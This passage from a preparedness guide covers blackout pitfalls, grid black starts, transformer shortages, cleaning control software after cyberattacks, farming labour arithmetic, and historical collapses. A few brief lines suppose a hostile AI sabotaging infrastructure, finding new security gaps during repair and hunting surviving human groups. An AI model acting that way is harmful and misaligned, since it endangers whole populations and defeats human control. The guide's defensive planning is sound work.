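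The survivalists' best reply is that a family can buy a farm even if it can't persuade its council to buy grain. If the neighbours refuse to prepare, the family's own store may be the only one it has. That is a good reason for a household to keep more than a week of food if it has the money and space, and to learn to grow some of its own, but a weak reason to move to a farm unless the family would enjoy farming even if no collapse came.

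For most households, the modest advice is a sensible limit on private spending. A town needs a more ambitious plan, and some of the people who most need to prepare cannot follow even the modest advice.

### Preparations that look useful and fail

Most rooftop solar panels stop supplying a house when the grid fails, even in full sun. Their inverter, which converts the panels' electricity for household use, shuts down so that it won't send power into lines that crews are repairing. To use the panels during an outage, the house needs equipment that disconnects it from the grid and an inverter that can run alone, usually with a battery. Owners can test whether their system works without the grid by switching off the main supply on a sunny day, after asking the installer how to do it safely.

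Gas boilers can fail in the same way, because most need electricity for their pumps and controls. A private well with an electric pump also fails unless it already has a hand pump or a small generator with the right connection.

An electric car can help early in a blackout. With the right socket, a 60 kWh battery could run a fridge for about 40 days if the fridge uses 1.5 kWh a day. But running the fridge leaves less charge for driving, and the owner can't refill the battery from a can of fuel. *Electric Vehicles Limit Equitable Access to Essential Services During Blackouts* (2024) warns that a long blackout could leave households that depend on these cars unable to reach essential services. A town that replaces all its council vehicles with electric ones should keep a few that run on stored fuel, or give some chargers their own power supply.

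Tins of vegetable seed bought for survival often contain lettuce, tomatoes and peppers, which provide few calories, and the seed may be dead by the time anyone opens the tin. Potatoes, peas or wheat that the owner has already grown are a much better choice.

A distant bunker is no use if its owners can't reach it. Someone who lives 300 kilometres away needs fuel and a clear road, and has to decide to leave before anyone knows how long the outage will last. Even if they arrive, they may find that the air filter, water pump or door has stopped working since their last visit.

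MCF's *Sju dagar*, an exercise in managing for at least a week without electricity, water or heating, is a cheap way to find such faults. A family can start with one weekend, and if it runs out of drinking water on Saturday evening, it can buy more on Monday.

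## Judge whether a community could rebuild

To rebuild, a community has to restore the services it lost and the industries that supply and repair them. Stockpiles and gardens keep people alive during a failure, but they don't end it. A town could feed itself for years with oxen and a hand pump and still be unable to make a bearing or a course of antibiotics.

How long rebuilding takes depends mainly on what broke. Engineers can restart an intact grid within days, but replacing destroyed transformers takes years. If the factories that make transformers have also stopped, the only evidence of how long recovery would take comes from ancient history and a few speculative estimates.

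### Restart a dead grid

Most power plants need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. They normally take it from the grid. After a total blackout, engineers need a black start, which means restarting the grid without power from another one. Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues (2019), in *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources*, describe how this works:

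1. Engineers check the damage and choose which plants to start first.
2. At one of these plants, a battery or small diesel generator powers the controls and cooling until the turbine can run.
3. The plant sends power through its transformer into a nearby line.
4. Operators set the switches so that this power reaches a second plant, which uses it to start. Engineers call the route a cranking path.
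5. Operators reconnect customers a few at a time. Supply has to match demand continuously, and motors draw about ten times their normal power as they start, so reconnecting a whole district at once could shut the plants down again.
6. Each group of plants and customers forms an electrical island. Operators bring neighbouring islands into step and join them.

A small generator can be enough to begin restarting a grid. After a blackout cut off more than 30 million people in the United States and Canada in 1965, the restart began with a 12-megawatt gas generator in Southampton, New York, according to Practical Engineering's *What Is A Black Start Of The Power Grid?* (2022). Operators usually start several separate sections of the grid, called islands, in case one fails. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, assumes in its planning that some of its starting plants won't work, and it can test them without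 warning, according to its *Grid Insights Black Start* (2025).

Hydropower plants are especially good at a black start, which means starting without electricity from the grid, because they need little power to start and their water is already behind the dam. They make up about 10% of US generating capacity but about 40% of the units that operators keep ready for a black start. Coal plants take many hours to heat their boilers, and nuclear plants usually need several days of tests and inspections. Gas turbines start quickly, but the pipelines that feed them may need electricity. A town near a dam could therefore get power early, although operators might send the first power to another plant or a hospital instead.

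The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 left the main equipment intact, and Spain's grid operator restored 99.95% of demand in less than 19 hours (Red Eléctrica, 2025). But several local restarts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. France and Morocco also supplied power. Some local network companies and power plants lost their voice links, which slowed the work. In a worldwide failure, no neighbouring grid would have power, so engineers would have to keep trying local restarts until one worked. They would have to hurry, because the batteries that operate substation switches often run down within a day.

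### Replace destroyed transformers

No restart procedure helps if the transformers have burnt out. Large ones can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and factories build most of them to order, so a spare from one substation may not fit another. Moersdorf and colleagues say production takes 12 to 24 months.

Buyers now wait even longer because the factories have a backlog. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's draft *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) put the wait at two to four years, up from months in 2020. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (May 2026) still reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. A government could move an emergency order to the front of the queue, but the factory would still need time to build the transformer.

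Recovery time also depends on how many transformers are destroyed. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers destroy 300 large transformers in a country with 30 suitable spares. If factories deliver ten a month from the end of the first year, the last of the other 270 will arrive more than three years after the attack. Engineers could restore power to some places sooner by moving surviving transformers and running only part of the grid. If grids failed worldwide, the transformer factories and the mills that make their special steel would also lack power.

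The best-known cyberattacks on power grids, in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, switched equipment off without destroying transformers. An outage of that kind would be much closer in length to the Iberian blackout than to the three-year wait for a new transformer. A town can ask its electricity company which large transformers its supply depends on and whether anyone has a spare that fits.

### Check that the software is clean

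After a software attack, operators can't simply switch everything back on, because an attacker that can still command even one control computer could use it to shut down the restored equipment.

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called RADICS to work out how to restart a grid from a total blackout during a cyberattack. According to Daily Energy Insider, the goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack. At an exercise on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, a CyberScoop reporter watched utility crews use a generator to restart one substation after another while dealing with new threats to the grid.

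The crews in the exercise could not be sure that the hackers had left their computers alone, so they sent people to flip the switches by hand. Researchers there also spent hours chasing a cyberattack that turned out to be a false alarm, according to Landis+Gyr, a company that sells grid equipment. Law in Action's *The Nightmare of Keeping the Lights On* reproduces a DARPA statement warning that false readings could also leave a whole area without power because nobody realised it needed restoring. The US Department of Energy now uses the exercise to train utilities, but T&D World noted that no one had yet had to attempt such a recovery after a real attack.

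To clean a control computer, technicians disconnect it, erase it and reinstall its software from a copy they made before the attack and kept offline. They check that the copy matches the manufacturer's original, test the computer on its own and watch it closely after reconnecting it. A recent backup may also be infected, since attackers sometimes spend months inside a network before they act. Technicians also have to close the gap that let the attackers in, or the clean computer will soon be infected again. An AI that is still active might find another gap while the technicians work.

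Even careful checks leave some doubt when there are many sites. If a grid has 200 substations and each has an independent 99% chance of being clean, the chance that all are clean is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Operators would do better to reconnect them in small groups that they can quickly separate again. They could restore some power sooner by running equipment manually, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015, but this takes many more people.

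### Why self-sufficiency can slow recovery

A town in which nearly everyone farms may survive but have few people free to repair machines, teach or trade. Moersdorf and colleagues point out that most people worked in farming before modern machinery and fertiliser. Reaping wheat would occupy only a small share of Palmerston North's residents for a few weeks, but people would also have to plough, weed, thresh, tend animals and dig gardens.

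Suppose a town of 20,000 has 12,000 people who are fit to work. The other 8,000 are children, older people and patients.

Farmers needed = residents ÷ people each farmer feeds

Other workers = people fit to work − farmers needed

If each farmer grows enough for two people, a town of 20,000 needs 10,000 farmers. They feed themselves, the 8,000 people who can't work and 2,000 workers in other jobs. If 1,500 of those workers have to carry water, cut firewood, nurse the sick and guard the stores, only 500 specialists are left to rebuild.

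| People each farmer feeds, including the farmer | Surplus per farmer | Farmers needed | Other workers | Specialists after 1,500 daily jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Food for 0.8 people | 11,110 | 890 | None |
| 2 | Food for 1 person | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 2.5 | Food for 1.5 people | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 | Food for 4 people | 4,000 | 8,000 | 6,500 |

A small improvement in farming can therefore make a large difference to recovery. When each farmer feeds 2.5 people instead of 2, the harvest per farmer grows by a quarter, but the number of specialists grows fivefold. Diesel for a few tractors frees mechanics and teachers from field work. A council could also exempt its electricians, machinists and nurses from farming and feed them from the common store.

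Trade matters because one town may not have enough work for each specialist. If a town needs a machinist for only 20 days a year, that person will spend most of the year farming and get little practice. Twelve such towns could give the machinist 240 days of work. If each town makes everything itself, perhaps none of them will have a good machinist. A town needs enough local food to survive, but it may recover faster if it buys some other goods from its neighbours.

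### Rodriguez's case for recovery

If the factories stay shut for decades, survivors may have to recreate industry from much simpler tools. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied this problem in 2019 and 2020 and concluded that they would probably succeed. She defines civilisational collapse as the near-total failure of food, water, power, transport, communications and government systems worldwide for more than six months.

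Rodriguez expects leftover food, fuel and tools to keep a reduced population alive for one to ten years, a "grace period" in which people could learn to farm. But if four billion people were alive at the start, she expects the stocks to last only several months to a year, and violent competition to reduce the population to between 10 million and 100 million. So even if she is right to be optimistic about humanity, nearly everyone in a particular town could die.

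She also calculates how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If 800 separate groups of 10,000 people each had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which is reasonable for local droughts and floods but not for a single hostile AI hunting all 800 groups.

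Rodriguez then argues that the survivors' descendants would rebuild industry. People invented farming separately in several parts of the world, so she thinks they could do it again. Industry arose only once, but the second attempt would start with books, scrap metal and machines to copy. She assumes it took roughly 10,000 years to get from farming to industry the first time, and divides that by how much each advantage might speed up the process.

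| What survivors would start with | Rodriguez's guess at the effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these effects make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take between 100 and 3,700 years. The largest effect comes from institutions and values, the guess Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the estimate is about 1,100 to 18,000 years. She later warned that parts of this work were likely substantially wrong. She also came to think permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder.

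### Test the assumptions

Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who can already live without industry, and she expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land and supplies they need. That is a good reason to expect humanity to survive, but few of those farmers live near towns in rich countries. Rebuilding also takes more people than surviving. Beckstead thinks a much smaller population could not sustain many modern industries, and quotes the economist Robin Hanson's view that 100 people could not support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one.

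Her argument about knowledge relies heavily on books. She considers the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 members died in the Arctic while local Inuit lived there successfully. She found nearly all the skills such explorers had lacked, or close substitutes, in a popular survival handbook. But someone can read how to hunt a seal or wind a motor and still fail to do it, so a machinist with three apprentices may help a town rebuild more than a shelf of manuals would.

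Salvaged tools and materials would help a community rebuild. People could cut up cars for steel and use generators they could not yet build. But these supplies would shrink each year, and some machines would stop working when a computer chip failed because no town could make a replacement. Hanson expects machines to fall into disrepair quickly in a very small society and doubts that its members could use much of what they read.

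The fuel in abandoned tanks would help for a while, but petrol and diesel deteriorate in storage. Arepo (2025) argues in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* that each civilisation uses up the most accessible resources and leaves harder ones for the next. That is a serious problem for a society restarting with hand tools, because much of the remaining coal and oil is deep underground. Hydropower, charcoal and scrap metal would make up for some of the shortage. In the first few years after a cyberattack, it would matter more to a town whether the existing wells and refineries could restart.

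Critics also object that writers in this field often leave "recovery" undefined. It could mean the return of steam engines, the technology of 1945 or today's average income, and these might be centuries apart. Arepo uses a far more ambitious standard, which requires a civilisation to eventually leave Earth. A recovery within 3,700 years would be of no use to a town, so its council could set targets such as running water in every home within 60 days, school for every child by the next autumn and locally made pump parts within two years.

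### How long did ancient societies take?

People can lose a technology for centuries even when they go on farming. Within a few decades of the end of Roman rule around 410, people in Britain had largely stopped using coins, making bricks and throwing pots on a wheel. English potters did not take up the wheel again until about the seventh century. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that specialised producers had depended on a wide market and could not continue without it. The historian Robin Fleming has shown that people also reused Roman scrap iron. Scrap can keep a community supplied while fewer and fewer people know how to make new metal.

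Greece lost writing altogether. Around 1200 BC, fires destroyed many of its palaces, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey broke up, and the Syrian trading city of Ugarit fell. Greek palace scribes had used a script called Linear B, mainly for accounts. With the palaces gone, nobody had a use for it, and Greeks did not write again for about 400 years. They then adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose ports on the coast of modern Lebanon had survived and kept trading. The Greeks regained writing through their links with other places, though very slowly.

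Whether a community can rebuild depends greatly on whether you mean a city or a whole people, as the Classic Maya collapse shows. Between about 750 and 910, cities in the southern lowlands, mostly in modern Guatemala, stopped putting up dated monuments, and people left many of them. Most of these cities never recovered. Forest covered the ruins, and much of the area had few inhabitants for the next thousand years. But the Maya as a people did recover. Cities farther north, such as Chichén Itzá, grew during or after this period, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

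The archaeologist Guy Middleton warns in *Understanding Collapse* (2017) that writers may use "collapse" for the end of a dynasty, a city, a population or a whole culture, and then assume that all of them ended together. Often a state fell apart while most of its people kept their language, farms and beliefs. So although Greece went 400 years without writing, we can't assume that Greeks took that long to get enough to eat.

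### Were ordinary people better off?

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter explains why people might gain when a state breaks up. Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, rules and infrastructure that people have to pay for. The first irrigation canal may greatly increase the harvest, but the tenth costs more and adds less. Eventually taxpayers get so little in return that they have less reason to hold the society together. A bad harvest or invasion that it could once have withstood then breaks it into smaller, simpler groups.

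The returns on complexity are hard to measure, so Tainter's theory is hard to test. It also doesn't fit a sudden AI-caused failure very well, since an attack could break a water system that was still worth far more than it cost. His view of modern countries is more relevant. He thought a failing state would usually get support from other countries or be absorbed by one, so the next true collapse would be global. Somalia, whose government fell three years after his book appeared, is at least a partial exception.

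Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many ancient states were systems of domination. When these states fell, he argues, ordinary people often fared better because they escaped taxes, forced labour and war. He points to skeletons as evidence that people grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. In Britain, average male height rose from about 169 centimetres in the Roman period to about 172 in the centuries that followed.

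Better food and less disease could explain that increase, but many people also moved to Britain from northern Europe in those centuries, and they may already have been taller. Even if life did improve, the skeletons of people who lived a hundred years later are poor evidence of how many died in the first winter.

Most people in Roman Britain were farmers, so when Roman tax collection ended, they still had their fields, seed and skills. If deliveries to a modern city stopped, an office worker would lose food, running water, medicine and a job at the same time. Tainter made an exception for people who could not produce their own food, and in rich countries that is now almost everyone. Kemp also expects a modern collapse to be far worse than the ancient ones, because people depend on global supply chains and few could return to farming.

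### Signs that a community could rebuild

A town can test its repair skills by asking local workers to fix a broken pump motor using only the tools and materials in town. This is a better test than counting engineering degrees. If only one person can do the job, the town should pay for an apprentice now.

The community should also list the parts that would stop its water, clinic, mill or tractors if they broke, such as bearings, seals, belts and fuses. Repairs are much easier when equipment is standard. If a town has ten pumps of the same model and two fail, workers can use parts from those two to repair the others. With ten different models, they might need ten sets of spares.

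For its links to other places to be useful, a town needs a radio contact who answers, a usable road and something to trade, not just a friendly agreement between mayors. A grain-growing town might offer to feed the electricity company's crews in return for early repairs. It can practise a smaller exchange every year, perhaps by sending a broken gearbox to a workshop in the next town and paying in flour.

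Some of the most important records now exist only on computers that would be off or infected. The town should print maps of its pipes and cables, the settings for its pumps, and lists of suppliers and skilled residents. It also needs paper records of who owns each field and workshop, because people may not repair a building if they think somebody else will claim it. The water company should keep a clean copy of its control software on a disc that it never leaves connected to the network. It should also keep the passwords and a computer that can read the disc.

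The company can test these records by asking a technician who did not write them to rebuild one control computer without the internet. The town should keep a second set in another building in case of fire.
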